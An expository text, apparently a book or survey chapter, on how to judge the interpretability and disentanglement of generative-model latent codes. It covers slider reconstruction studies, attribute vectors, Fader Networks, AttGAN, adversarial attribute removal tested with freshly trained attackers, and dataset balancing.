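In the smile example, raising z₂ first and z₃ second gives the same face as the reverse, because each edit only adds a number to the code. Dehdarirad, Felsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Commutator-Induced Uncertainty in VAEs*, study a type of VAE in which the order can matter. Each coordinate tᵢ in this model controls a transformation of a vector that the decoder turns into an image. The transformation is a matrix

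Gᵢ = exp(tᵢAᵢ),

where the model learns Aᵢ, and exp is the matrix exponential. Applying two edits in succession means multiplying by two matrices, and their product can depend on the order. Moving and turning an object is a familiar example. If a point at (1, 0) moves one unit to the right and then turns 90 degrees anticlockwise about the origin, it ends at (0, 2). If it turns first and then moves, it ends at (1, 1).

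To measure the effect, Dehdarirad and colleagues apply two edits in both orders and compare the decoded images:

Δᵢⱼ = average of ‖D(GᵢGⱼv) − D(GⱼGᵢv)‖,

where v is the vector for an image, and D is the decoder. On dSprites, they combined an axis that mostly moved an ellipse with one that mostly rotated it. With larger steps, the ellipse ended up in a different place and at a different angle depending on the order.

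They also tried this on CelebA with one axis for head pose and another for lighting and general appearance. Reversing the order of the traversals changed the eyebrows, eyes, nose, jawline, outline of the face, and boundary between face and hair. Traversing each axis separately could not have shown this. For CelebA, however, they showed only example pictures for one pair of axes and did not measure how large or common the effect is.

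The effect also reflects the model more than it reflects faces. A photograph depends on where the head and the lamp end up, not on which moved first. The second phase of training penalizes the model if reversing the order of two edits changes the image less than the matrices would suggest, so the visible differences could be partly a product of that penalty. The order matters only when someone makes edits one after another, because the model combines all the coordinates in a single step when it rebuilds an image in the normal way.

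### Rebuilding a target image with sliders

Before *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021), researchers rarely tested whether people understand a set of axes. In the paper's main task, a participant sees a starting image, a target image and one slider for each axis. Moving a slider changes the code and immediately redraws the image. The participant tries to match the target while the screen shows the percentage of agreement. In the first experiment, 90% agreement counted as success, and participants could skip a target after 30 seconds.

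For comparison, other participants did a task closer to reading a traversal. They saw an image and had to guess whether its value on one axis was low, medium or high. Some could consult traversals of that axis, with seven pictures in each of five rows. Others could consult groups of eight example images for each of the three levels.

Ross and colleagues used dSprites and a set of artificial curves, each the sum of a straight line and a sine wave. The curves' five factors are the line's slope and height and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase. For each data set, they compared a plain autoencoder, a VAE and a decoder whose inputs are the true factors. All three models had five axes. Each combination of data set and task had 15 participants recruited online, for a total of 90 people, and everyone worked with all three models. The table gives the slider task results and the models' DCI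 disentanglement scores.

| Data | Model | DCI | Targets matched | Rated difficulty (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | known factors | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Curves | autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Curves | VAE | 0.40 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Curves | known factors | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

The slider task clearly separated the known-factor models from the autoencoders on both data sets, but the guessing tasks did not do so reliably. When participants could consult example images, they guessed correctly more often for the known-factor model than for the autoencoder on dSprites (75% against 61%), but less often on the curves (65% against 81%). None of the differences between models in the guessing tasks was significant after correction for the study's 435 statistical tests.

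A likely reason, based on participants who thought aloud, is that they looked for pictures similar to the one in the question and didn't try to work out what the axis meant. One participant described this as "blind trust" in visual matching. For the autoencoder on the curves, the examples of high and low values were sometimes so uniform that matching was trivial.

By contrast, some axes of the known-factor models were easy to understand but hard to judge from pictures. A shape rotated by almost 360 degrees looks the same as one that is barely rotated, so people could hardly tell "high" from "low". The layout mattered too. With traversals, people guessed vertical position almost perfectly but had trouble with horizontal position, where the shape moved in the same direction as the row of pictures.

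The curves also provide a real case of the problem in the smile example. The wave is

amplitude × sin(frequency × time + phase),

so when the amplitude is close to zero, changing the frequency barely alters the curve. Participants found such changes hard to detect. The known-factor code has perfect DCI and MIG scores, so even a fully disentangled code can have axes that look unused from some starting points.

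These results are stronger evidence against multiple-choice questions as a test of understanding than against traversals. People could answer correctly without understanding the axis, or understand it and still answer wrongly. By contrast, a participant using the sliders on dSprites correctly named all five axes of the known-factor model while working on the first target. They also noticed that two axes of the VAE moved the shape diagonally, which fits the partial entanglement in the VAE's scores.

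### Handwritten digits and a rival explanation

Ross and colleagues then tested seven models of handwritten digits from the MNIST data set, with 15 new participants for each model. Digits have no complete list of known factors, so there was no known-factor model. Success required 75% agreement with the target. With five axes, the completion rates were:

| Model | Targets matched |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 38% |
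| VAE | 40% |
| InfoGAN | 51% |
| β-TCVAE | 62% |
| Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 73% |

The semi-supervised model had learned from labels to use a separate ten-way control for the digit's identity. With ten continuous axes, its completion rate was 71%, while the autoencoder's was 35%.

This is some of the best evidence that methods designed for disentanglement also help people, but it is stronger for some models than others. The β-TCVAE's lead over the autoencoder is about 2.7 standard errors, which would be convincing as a single planned comparison but not as one among hundreds. The evidence for the semi-supervised model's advantage is stronger, particularly for the error that accumulated while people worked, but that model was trained with some labels.

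The completion rates probably understate the differences, because Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who failed on every target. They kept 42% of participants for the ten-axis autoencoder and 88% for the semi-supervised model of the same size. If the excluded participants are counted as matching no targets, the completion rates become about 15% and 62%.

Another ten people thought aloud while using three of the models, and they could type in names for the axes. Five of them used the five-axis versions. At most one of these five named any given axis of the autoencoder, but four named the semi-supervised model's digit control, all with words such as "digit" or "number". Two people labelled the same β-TCVAE axis "3-5-6" and "3-5-blob", so they agreed about its effect, but the axis changed which digit appeared as well as how it was written.

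However, people can match a target without understanding the axes. Several participants moved one slider at a time and watched whether the agreement rose. One said this took so little thought that they could "hold a conversation" while doing it. A model could therefore do well because it can draw fewer different images, leaving a smaller space to search. The β-TCVAE reconstructed digits less accurately than the autoencoder (an error of 25.4 against 15.5), which suggests that its range of images was narrower.

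Ross and colleagues accept that this may have had some effect but give two counterexamples. The semi-supervised model reconstructed digits more accurately than the β-TCVAE, with an error of 20.8, so it presumably had a larger search space, but people did better with it. The known-factor model could reproduce every curve exactly, yet it had the highest completion rate on the curves. People also improved most consistently over successive targets with the known-factor and semi-supervised models, as one would expect if they were learning what the sliders did.

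The size of the search space is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but a space can also be easier to search for other reasons unrelated to understanding. If each slider affects a separate property, adjusting one at a time works well even for someone who doesn't know what the properties are. The digit control is an extreme case, since a person can find the right digit by trying all ten settings. A simple program that adjusts one slider at a time would be a useful baseline, because any advantage people had over it would be better evidence of understanding.

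The task also doesn't require people to predict the effect of a change, since the image updates as soon as they move a slider. Participants who understood the axes often knew in advance which slider to move and in which direction, but the researchers learned this from the participants' comments, not from the completion rate. Eight of the ten people who thought aloud about digits also said that the agreement measure did not match their own sense of similarity.

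It is uncertain how far the findings carry over to faces, because the models had five or ten continuous axes and the images were small and black and white. Ross and colleagues suggest that a code with 100 axes may be too large for anyone to understand unless only a few axes matter at a time.

A later experiment, *GANSlider* (2022), supports this concern. Its 138 participants tried to reconstruct images from a generative model using one to ten sliders, with and without preview pictures along each slider. Controlling the model could become difficult even with no more than ten sliders.

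### Measuring a traversal

Zhu, Xu and Tao measure the length of each row of pictures to make traversals less dependent on a viewer's judgement. They use an image-recognition network to estimate how different neighbouring pictures look, then add up these perceptual distances. In their example with wall and floor colour, the total was lowest when the axes lined up with the two colours.

A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose that moving one unit along either original axis changes the picture by a distance of 1, and that the total distance is the sum of the wall and floor changes. After the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, moving one unit along either of them changes each colour by 0.71 units, for a total distance of 1.41.

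The score, called traversal perceptual length, adds up the row lengths of all active axes. A low total suggests disentanglement, and the calculation needs no labels. Zhu, Xu and Tao applied it to 1,800 dSprites models that Locatello and colleagues had trained. Its rank correlation with DCI was 0.44 across all the models and 0.72 among those with more than four active axes. The correlation is weaker across all the models because a model can get a low total by encoding only a few factors, so a short traversal may mean that the code is missing information.

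Lang and colleagues use heatmaps to show which parts of an image respond to an axis. For each of 1,000 CelebA images, they vary one axis over 1,000 values and calculate how much each pixel changes. They average these changes over the images and over five training runs, so the heatmaps depend much less on the choice of starting image or run.

Averaging over runs requires matching the axes first, because the first axis in one run may correspond to the third in another. The program takes the run with the most informative axes as a reference and pairs its axes with those of each other run, starting with the pair whose heatmaps are most similar. This makes the averages easier to read, but similarity between the matched heatmaps is then not independent evidence that the runs learned the same axes.

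In the CelebA model, Lang and colleagues identify axes for sex, hair, skin tone and lighting, head orientation, and background. A viewer has to look at the decoded images to name these axes, because the heatmaps show where the pixels change but not how. A wider smile and darker lipstick, for example, could produce similar bright patches around the mouth.

Averages can also hide interactions. In the smile example, if z₂ and z₃ follow the usual prior, the average variance caused by moving z₂ is twice that caused by moving z₃. These averages correctly show that both axes are active, but a decoder with w = 1.41z₂ + z₃, in which the axes don't interact, would give the same averages.

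### Asking a model to describe the pictures

Multimodal models, which accept both text and images, can describe a traversal in words. In *Explaining latent representations of generative models with large multimodal models*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4-vision rows of eleven pictures from VAEs with six axes. They asked for several descriptions of each row and measured how similar the descriptions were. If they differed too much, the system reported that there was no clear explanation.

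When an axis changed several factors at once, GPT-4-vision typically mentioned only one. This is a serious weakness for checking disentanglement, because the description makes an entangled axis sound disentangled. It also over-reported colour changes and often missed changes in size, position and orientation. In one example from Shapes3D, it described a change in wall orientation as a change in background colour. GPT-4-vision is an early multimodal model, and later ones may make fewer of these errors.

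In *LatentExplainer*, a follow-up from the same group, Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2024) made two rows for the same axis while varying something else in the code. This is a good way to look for interactions, since an axis like z₃ in the smile example would behave differently in the two rows. But they told the model in the prompt that the rows "show the same pattern of change despite other variations", so they assumed the consistency that they could have used the rows to test, a problem that better vision would not solve.

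The improvement depended heavily on this prompt. For a β-TCVAE trained on high-quality CelebA images, the researchers compared GPT-4o's descriptions with those of three human annotators, scoring the overlap in wording from 0 to 100. GPT-4o scored 11.1 on its own and 29.9 with the full method, but only 6.1 when the method omitted the statement about a shared pattern. The annotators had seen the same prompts as the models, so the higher agreement may partly reflect a shared assumption, and it doesn't establish that the descriptions were complete.

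In *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic*, a benchmark for video and other sequences, Barami, Berman and colleagues (2025) advise using pictures as a complementary diagnostic, not as the main evidence. Pictures are useful for exposing particular failures. In one example, a model should have transferred purple hair from one animated character to another but turned the hair green. However, they warn that pictures can mislead when a data set has many attributes or a model's output varies by chance, because both make it easier to select flattering examples.

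A vision-language model could check every picture in a row for a whole list of attributes if its labels could replace human ones. In a test on 100 samples from a set of real face videos, one such model agreed with human annotators on sex every time, on hair colour 84% of the time and on lighting only 72% of the time. Its labels therefore could not be used to reliably rule out that an axis for hair colour also changes the lighting.

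## What does an attribute edit prove when labels supplied the control?

An edited portrait can look the same whether the model separated the attribute without labels or learned it from them, but the two cases support different conclusions about the latent code. Control over an attribute can come from three sources.

| Source of control | When labels come in | What a successful edit shows |
|---|---|---|
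| An axis found without labels | never; a person names the axis afterwards | Training on images alone gave this axis control of the attribute, at least for the faces shown |
| A direction computed afterwards | after training | The code carries the attribute, and the decoder responds along that direction |
| An attribute input built into training | during training | The decoder responds to the label |

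Only an edit along a single axis gives evidence about whether the code is disentangled. The rotated code for smile and hair brightness also has a smile direction, so adding an attribute vector can produce the same picture whether the code is entangled or disentangled.

A built-in attribute input is even less informative about the code, because the code stays fixed during the edit and only the label changes.

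### Attribute vectors in the VAE/GAN

The best-known early face edits with attribute vectors came from a project mainly meant to produce sharper images, *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*. An ordinary VAE compares the original and rebuilt images pixel by pixel, so shifting a face slightly to one side can produce a large error even though a person would barely notice the shift. To avoid this, Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015) combined a VAE with a GAN and used the GAN's discriminator to compare the images.

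Their VAE/GAN has three networks: an encoder, a decoder that doubles as the GAN's generator, and a discriminator that estimates the probability Dis(x) that an image x is a real photograph. Let d(x) be the activity in one hidden layer of the discriminator and x̃ the rebuilt image. Apart from a constant, the reconstruction error is

½‖d(x) − d(x̃)‖².

The training loss adds this error to the usual KL penalty and a GAN term,

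log Dis(x) + log(1 − Dis(x̃)) + log(1 − Dis(x′)),

where x′ is an image decoded from a random code. The discriminator learns to raise the GAN term and the decoder to lower it. The encoder receives only the KL penalty and the reconstruction error, while the decoder receives the reconstruction error, with an adjustable weight, and the GAN term. The discriminator must not learn from the reconstruction error, because it could reduce that error to zero by responding identically to every image.

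Larsen and colleagues trained this model on CelebA without labels. They then used the 40 labels to compute an attribute vector for each attribute:

v = (mean code of images with the attribute) − (mean code of images without it).

Editing a face meant encoding it, adding v and decoding the result. The published examples include added eyeglasses and bangs, and the new bangs matched the colour and texture of each person's hair. The same vector changed different faces in different ways, so the decoder was not just pasting in a fixed pattern.

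Larsen and colleagues call the edits imperfect and warn that such a simple method will have problems with highly correlated attributes, such as heavy makeup and lipstick.

These edits are evidence about what the model learned without labels. The formula gives a vector for any division of the images, but a meaningless division would give a tiny one. For example, if the code has 128 independent axes, each with a standard deviation of 1, splitting 200,000 images in half at random gives a vector with a length of about 0.05. Adding that vector should change almost nothing, so a vector that reliably adds glasses must reflect a real difference between the codes of images with and without glasses.

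However, a difference between averages is little help in classifying individual faces. Suppose that positions along the glasses direction are normally distributed in each group with a standard deviation of 1, and that the average is 1 for faces with glasses and 0 for faces without them. The best cut-off, 0.5, would classify only 69% of the faces correctly.

Larsen and colleagues describe their representation as having "disentangled factors of variation". The edits don't establish disentanglement as defined here, because an attribute vector can combine every latent axis.

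Their quantitative test doesn't establish it either, because it used separate models that were trained with attribute labels as input. These were a VAE, a GAN and a VAE/GAN, trained on another set of photographs, Labeled Faces in the Wild. The models then generated faces from the labels of test photographs, and a separately trained network estimated the attributes of those faces. The table compares these estimates with the requested attributes.

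| Images | Cosine similarity (best of ten) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Real test photographs | 0.919 | 14.2 |
| VAE | 0.903 | 27.6 |
| GAN | 0.889 | 27.9 |
| VAE/GAN | 0.911 | 22.4 |

The network also makes errors on real photographs, so its error of 14.2 there is a reasonable baseline. The VAE/GAN's error is 8.2 above that baseline, and the VAE's is 13.4 above it. This is good evidence that the VAE/GAN follows requested attributes more accurately than the VAE, but it doesn't test the attribute vectors.

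Hou, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Variational Autoencoder with Deep Feature Consistent and Generative Adversarial Training*, also edited faces after training, using a code with 100 axes. They compared images in the hidden layers of VGGNet, an existing image-recognition network, rather than those of the discriminator. They concluded that facial attributes can be modelled linearly in the learned code. This claim is again about directions in the code rather than its axes.

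### Fader Networks

*Fader Networks* (Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues, 2017) uses attribute labels in training. Its encoder turns a photograph into a code of 2,048 numbers, and its decoder receives this code together with the labels. The labels are yes or no during training, but a user can later choose values in between, like moving a fader on a mixing console.

If such a model learns only to rebuild photographs, the decoder ignores the labels. The code already contains enough to draw a person's glasses, so a label for glasses adds nothing. Lample and colleagues therefore trained the encoder to remove the attribute from the code. For one attribute with true value y, training repeats these steps:

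1. The encoder turns the photograph x into a code E(x).
2. A discriminator estimates the attribute from the code alone. It adjusts its weights to reduce −log P(y | E(x)), where P is the probability it assigns.
3. The decoder rebuilds the photograph from the code and the true label, giving D(E(x), y).
4. The encoder and decoder adjust their weights to reduce

‖D(E(x), y) − x‖² − λ log P(1 − y | E(x)).

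1 − y is the wrong value of the attribute, so the encoder's loss falls when the discriminator makes mistakes. After training, the discriminator is no longer needed, and a user edits a face by changing the label.

A large λ removes more information and blurs the images, while a small λ lets the decoder ignore the label. Lample and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 0.0001 over the first 500,000 training steps, a slow increase they describe as critical.

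The encoder's reward is highest when the discriminator is confidently wrong. But if the discriminator is wrong 99% of the time, the code still contains a lot of information about the attribute, because reversing the discriminator's answers would make them right 99% of the time. The method relies on the discriminator continuing to learn and correct its mistakes. *Adversarial Learning of Disentangled and Generalizable Representations of Visual Attributes* (Oldfield, Panagakis and Nicolaou, 2019) avoids this problem by rewarding uncertainty. Its model has a separate code for each attribute, and classifiers for all the other attributes should give every possible answer the same probability when applied to that code.

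### What the human ratings imply

Lample and colleagues asked online workers whether images looked like real photographs and which attribute value they showed. They also tested IcGAN for comparison, an earlier model that adds an encoder to a GAN with attribute inputs. "Rebuilt" images kept the true label, and "edited" images had one label reversed. All figures are percentages.

| Images | Judged real: mouth | Smile | Glasses | Attribute correct: mouth | Smile | Glasses |
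|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 92.6 | 87.0 | 88.6 | 89.0 | 88.3 | 97.6 |
| Fader, rebuilt | 88.4 | 75.2 | 78.8 | 91.8 | 90.1 | 94.5 |
| Fader, edited | 79.0 | 31.4 | 45.3 | 66.2 | 97.1 | 76.6 |
| IcGAN, rebuilt | 22.7 | 21.7 | 14.8 | 88.1 | 91.7 | 86.2 |
| IcGAN, edited | 11.4 | 22.9 | 9.6 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 47.5 |

Fader Networks clearly gave better control than IcGAN, whose edits usually left the mouth and smile unchanged. Both questions were necessary, because people recognised the intended expression in 97% of the smile edits but took only 31% of the images for real photographs. Lample and colleagues did not test whether the edited faces still looked like the same person. They cite the low reconstruction error, but that was measured on faces reconstructed with their original labels.

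They also mistakenly take the edited images as confirmation that the code is free of the attribute. An edit can succeed even when the code still contains information about it. Suppose the decoder computes the strength of a smile as 0.8 times the label plus 0.2 times a trace of the original smile left in the code, where both are 0 or 1. Given the true label, the decoder reproduces the expression in every photograph correctly. Changing the label of a serious face from 0 to 1 raises the smile from 0 to 0.8, which most people would accept as a smile. But anyone who can find the trace in the code can still read the original expression perfectly.

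The ratings are evidence against complete removal. The rated photographs were split evenly between the two values of the attribute. If codes from smiling and serious faces had the same distribution, pairing them with true or reversed labels would give the same mixture of codes and labels, and therefore the same mixture of pictures. Rebuilt and edited images should then get the same ratings, apart from sampling error. But correct answers about the mouth fell from 92% for rebuilt images to 66% for edited ones, and the share of smile images judged real fell from 75% to 31%. With 100 images in each group, chance is unlikely to explain these drops. If the model received several labels at once, part of the gap could come from unusual combinations created by changing only one label.

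### AttGAN checks the picture instead

In *AttGAN*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2017) argue that requiring an attribute-free code is "excessive". Editing only requires the resulting picture to have the right attributes, and removing information from the code can blur the face or distort other details.

A yes/no label for glasses, for example, doesn't specify whether someone wears sunglasses or thin frames, so the code has to carry the style. But a code that describes sunglasses also reveals that the person wears glasses, unless the codes of people without glasses describe imaginary frames just as often. A model could do this in principle, but it would have to use part of the code for objects that aren't in the photograph.

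AttGAN therefore places no such restriction on the code. Let a be the true labels of a photograph and b the requested ones. The encoder and decoder learn from three signals:

- With the true labels a, the decoder should rebuild the original photograph. The error is the sum of the absolute pixel differences, with weight 100.
- With the requested labels b, a classifier that learned from real photographs should find those attributes in the edited image. This error has weight 10.
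- A GAN discriminator should find the edited image realistic, with weight 1.

He and colleagues trained one model for 13 CelebA attributes and removed the training signals one at a time. Without the classifier's signal, the model rebuilt the original face. Without the reconstruction signal, the attributes were correct but the person's identity changed. Without the discriminator, the model returned the original face with some noise. They suspect that this noise made the classifier detect attributes that weren't visible. Checking the picture with one network can therefore fail in much the same way as checking the code with one network. They measured editing accuracy with a separate classifier that had played no part in training.

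When AttGAN was also required to keep its latent code free of attribute information, its edits still had the right attributes, but the images had visible flaws and the shape of the nose and mouth changed. This supports the argument against that requirement for editing, though the evidence consists of example pictures.

AttGAN's success also shows how little an edit reveals about a code. Its code can keep the original hair colour, and the decoder can learn to override it with the label. Some information also bypasses the code through skip connections, which carry activity from earlier layers of the encoder straight to the decoder. *Latent Space Factorisation and Manipulation via Matrix Subspace Projection* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2019) notes that the published program for Fader Networks has skip connections too, although the Fader Networks paper doesn't mention them. A discriminator that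 receives only the code can't detect an attribute that reaches the decoder through these connections.

Li and colleagues also tested how much control remains when one model handles all 40 CelebA attributes. Fifty people judged whether edited images showed the requested combinations of smiling and an open or closed mouth. They rated 37% of the Fader images and 48% of the AttGAN images as perfect, against 68% for Li and colleagues' method. This task was much harder than the original ones. AttGAN's images were still closest to real photographs by a standard measure of image quality. Even a method's controllability therefore depends on the set of attributes it has to handle.

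Li and colleagues' method keeps the attributes in the code but assigns them known directions. It learns a matrix M such that Mz, a set of weighted sums of the code z, matches the labels y. The loss is

‖Mz − y‖² + ‖z − Mᵀy‖²,

where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. The second part penalises anything in the code that the labels don't account for, while the reconstruction error works against this penalty. To edit a face, one replaces Mz with the requested labels and leaves the perpendicular part of the code alone. Li and colleagues checked the pictures and confirmed that the rows of M were nearly perpendicular. Neither check rules out that the rest of the code still reveals the attributes in a way that no weighted sum can detect.

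### Why one defeated discriminator is not enough

A discriminator can fail to detect an attribute because the attribute is gone or because the discriminator tests for the wrong pattern. Suppose two coordinates are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a person is smiling exactly when the two have the same sign. No weighted sum of the coordinates separates the smiling faces from the serious ones, but their product does.

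Adversarial training makes such failures more likely. The encoder changes in response to how the discriminator currently detects the attribute, so it can shift the information into a form the discriminator doesn't yet detect. The discriminator then has to learn a new pattern while the code keeps changing. A classifier trained from scratch on the finished code has an easier task because the code is fixed.

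Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPER*, give this asymmetry a precise form with the same kind of lower bound on mutual information that InfoGAN uses. Let C be the attribute, R the code, and q(C|R) the probability that a classifier assigns to the correct value. Then

I(C; R) ≥ H(C) − E[−log q(C|R)].

For a yes/no attribute that applies to half of the people, H(C) is 1 bit. If a classifier's average loss on new people is 0.6 bits, the code must carry at least 0.4 bits about the attribute. If the loss is 1 bit, as with pure guessing, the lower bound is 0 bits, which is true of any code. A successful classifier therefore proves that information remains, but failure alone doesn't show whether any does.

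### Tests with freshly trained classifiers

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed how misleading a training discriminator can be. They trained a network to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, using a discriminator to push the network to remove the race, gender or age of the tweet's author from its internal code. The race labels were estimated from the author's location and wording. Each attribute had two equally common values, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

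During training, the discriminator's accuracy stayed around 50%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the code and trained a new classifier on it, which they call an attacker. The attacker had the same architecture and training data as the discriminator.

| Main task and attribute | Attacker's accuracy without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
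| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information about race but very little about gender or age. On new tweets, the attacker's accuracy for sentiment and race was even higher, at 59.7%. Attackers could also recover the attributes from the codes of the training tweets, so the problem wasn't just that the encoder failed to generalise to new ones.

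Elazar and Goldberg tried larger discriminators, stronger penalties and groups of up to ten discriminators. In the sentiment and race setting, five discriminators reduced the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the model failed to learn the main task. No version removed all the information about the protected attribute in every setting. They advise researchers to check removal with a separately trained attacker, preferably on unseen data.

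Similar leaks occur in image codes. *Demystifying Inter-Class Disentanglement* (Gabbay and Hoshen, 2019) examined models that separate a class, such as a person's identity or a car model, from the remaining content, such as pose. Gabbay and Hoshen trained new classifiers to identify the class from the content code, which should not contain it.

| Method | Car model identified | Person identified (CelebA) |
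|---|---|---|
| DrNet, trained against a discriminator | 26% | 3% |
| ML-VAE, with a KL penalty | 77% | 17% |
| Gabbay and Hoshen's method | below 1% | below 1% |
| Guessing | below 1% | below 1% |

Their own method learns one shared code for all images of a class and adds noise of fixed strength to the content codes, without training against a discriminator. When they used a KL penalty instead of fixed noise, 126 of the 128 axes in one model became pure noise, but the other two became very precise, so those two could still carry a good deal of information. Their method's result is encouraging because the same test exposed leaks in the other methods, but it doesn't prove complete removal.

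### Attribute leakage from face codes in 2026

The most thorough recent tests concern face recognition. Face recognition systems compare codes instead of photographs, and anyone who steals the codes may be able to infer a person's gender or ethnicity. The codes come from recognition networks and have no decoder, so they are not strictly latent codes, but removing an attribute from them poses the same problem.

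In one version of Öztürk and colleagues' method, the classifier used during training predicted gender with at most 51.8% accuracy, but a separately trained attacker reached at least 62.2% with the same models. Both figures give women and men equal weight, so guessing scores 50%. Part of the gap may come from noise, because the training penalty acted on noisy samples of the code, while the attacker received the noise-free means. The result is therefore relevant to VAEs, whose mean usually serves as the code.

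The type of attacker made an even larger difference. Applying LEACE, which adjusts codes so that linear classifiers can't recover an attribute, reduced a linear attacker's accuracy in predicting gender from 65.1% to 48.0%. A nonlinear attacker's accuracy barely changed, going from 95.8% to 96.0%. Someone who tested only the linear attacker would have concluded that the codes no longer contained information about gender.

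Öztürk and colleagues therefore judged each method by the strongest of four types of attacker. Their full method, TEMPER, kept that attacker's accuracy for gender at or below 52.5%, but it also made recognition worse. With a threshold that wrongly accepts one in 1,000 pairs of different people, the system recognised 82.4% of matching pairs, down from 97.6% with the original codes. The results also depended on the attackers' training data. For one version of the ethnicity model, with four groups and a 25% chance of guessing correctly, accuracy rose from 36.2% to 53.4% when the attackers trained on data closer to the test photographs.

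Some of the trade-off is unavoidable, because a code that identifies a person by itself also determines every attribute that has the same label in all of their photographs. It can still hide whether they are smiling, since that changes from one photograph to the next. A face editor can preserve identity and keep a constant attribute out of the code only if the decoder needs the label as well as the code to determine who the person is.

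*FaceLinkGen* (2026) attacked face-recognition systems that protect their stored data. The attack trains a network to recover something close to the ordinary face code from the protected version, then generates a face from the recovered code. Gender, race and age remained visible in these faces. The attacker supplied no attribute labels, so the attributes had to come from the protected data, which makes the faces strong evidence of what that data encodes.

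### What a controllable model leaves unexplained

The edits by Larsen, Lample, He and their colleagues show that a person can request an attribute and often get it, though the degree of control varies. When the attribute is a built-in input, people chose its name before training. That name explains one input to the decoder, but the 2,048 numbers in a Fader Network's code remain unnamed. Even if training removed all information about smiling from the code, we would learn only one thing that those numbers do not represent.

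Two tests are needed to find out whether the remaining code still affects the smile. Freshly trained attackers of several types, tested on new people, can show whether the code still contains information about the smile. To find out whether the decoder uses that information, one can set the label to "smiling" for every face and compare the images decoded from originally smiling and originally serious photographs. In the example with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the smiles would have strengths of 1 and 0.8, so the code would still be contributing. The two groups can also differ in other ways, such as age, so the faces compared would have to be otherwise similar.

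Showing that the remaining code is interpretable would require the same evidence as for any other code. With the labels held fixed, people would have to name its axes or directions, predict their effects on new faces, and find out how much the names leave out.

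## What else changes when attributes occur together in the data?

When two attributes often occur together in the photographs, editing one tends to change the other. Sometimes this happens because the model encodes both on one axis. But it can also happen with a perfectly disentangled code, because an attribute vector is the difference between the codes of two groups of people, and the groups may differ in more than the attribute that defines them.

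### A smile vector that changes gender

In an invented example, a code has two axes. Axis 1 is 1 for a smiling face and 0 for any other, and axis 2 is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. Each axis responds to one factor, so the code is disentangled. Women make up 65% of the smiling faces in the data and 45% of the rest.

| Group | Mean of axis 1 | Mean of axis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 1 | 0.65 |
| Not smiling | 0 | 0.45 |
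| Difference (smile vector) | 1 | 0.20 |

Adding the vector (1, 0.20) once makes a face smile and shifts it slightly towards the female end of axis 2. Adding it three times for a stronger effect moves the face 0.6 along that axis, more than half the way from man to woman. Subtracting the vector to remove a smile makes the face more masculine.

The smile vector correctly measures how the average smiling person in the collection differs from the average person who isn't smiling. Part of that difference is that a larger share of the smiling people are women.

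Making the share of women equal in both groups removes the problem. If 100 smiling faces include 65 women and 35 men, counting each man 1.86 times makes the group half women. If 100 faces that are not smiling include 45 women and 55 men, counting each woman 1.22 times does the same. The means are then (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5), so the smile vector is (1, 0).

White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, describes a real case from an online service that automatically added smiles to faces and removed them. Its smile vector came from a VAE trained on CelebA, and removing a smile also made faces look more male. By White's counts, women are 65% of the smiling faces in CelebA and 52% of the others. This moderate imbalance, which would give a vector of (1, 0.13) in the two-axis code, was enough for a visible effect. White balanced the data by repeating images from the smaller groups, and in the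 published examples the smile could then change without the gender changing.

The same correction separated smiling from an open mouth. About 75% of the smiling faces in CelebA have an open mouth, compared with 23% of the other faces. The two also go together outside the dataset, since a smile often parts the lips. Balancing still gave White separate vectors for the two attributes, which he could apply in different amounts, for example to produce a smile with a closed mouth.

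Other researchers have used balancing as a precaution. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) balances the smiling and male labels before computing the vectors for other attributes. *Multi-Attribute Balanced Sampling for Disentangled GAN Controls* (2021) aims for the same number of images for every combination of attributes. The number of combinations doubles with each attribute, so ten attributes give 1,024 groups, some of which will be nearly empty. A generator can produce more images for the rare groups. Otherwise researchers have to repeat the few images available, and the vector then depends heavily on a handful of people. Balancing also requires a label for every attribute that should stay constant.

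### Directions from a classifier

Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, took directions from linear classifiers instead of group averages. They studied two GANs for faces, PGGAN and StyleGAN. The procedure for each attribute was as follows:

1. Generate 500,000 faces from random codes.
2. Score each face with a network that has learned the attribute from CelebA labels.
3. Take the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest.
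4. Train a linear classifier on the codes of 70% of these faces, and keep the rest for testing.

The classifier separates the two groups with a flat boundary, and the direction n is the unit vector perpendicular to that boundary. Moving a face's code from z to z + αn edits the face, and α sets the strength of the edit.

For PGGAN, the boundaries correctly classified over 95% of the test faces for all five attributes: pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. They correctly classified over 75% of the 480,000 faces left out of the two extreme groups. The lower figure is the better guide to ordinary faces, because the test faces were ones the scoring network had classified with high confidence.

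In the two-axis example, this kind of classifier would find the direction (1, 0) without any balancing, because axis 1 separates the smiling faces perfectly. But a classifier can't avoid a mixture that is required for the generator to reproduce a correlation in the data. PGGAN draws each coordinate of its code independently from a standard normal distribution. If two attribute scores are weighted sums of such a code, with directions n₁ and n₂, the correlation between the scores is n₁ · n₂, the cosine of the angle between the directions. So if the generator reproduces a correlation between age and eyeglasses, their directions can't be perpendicular.

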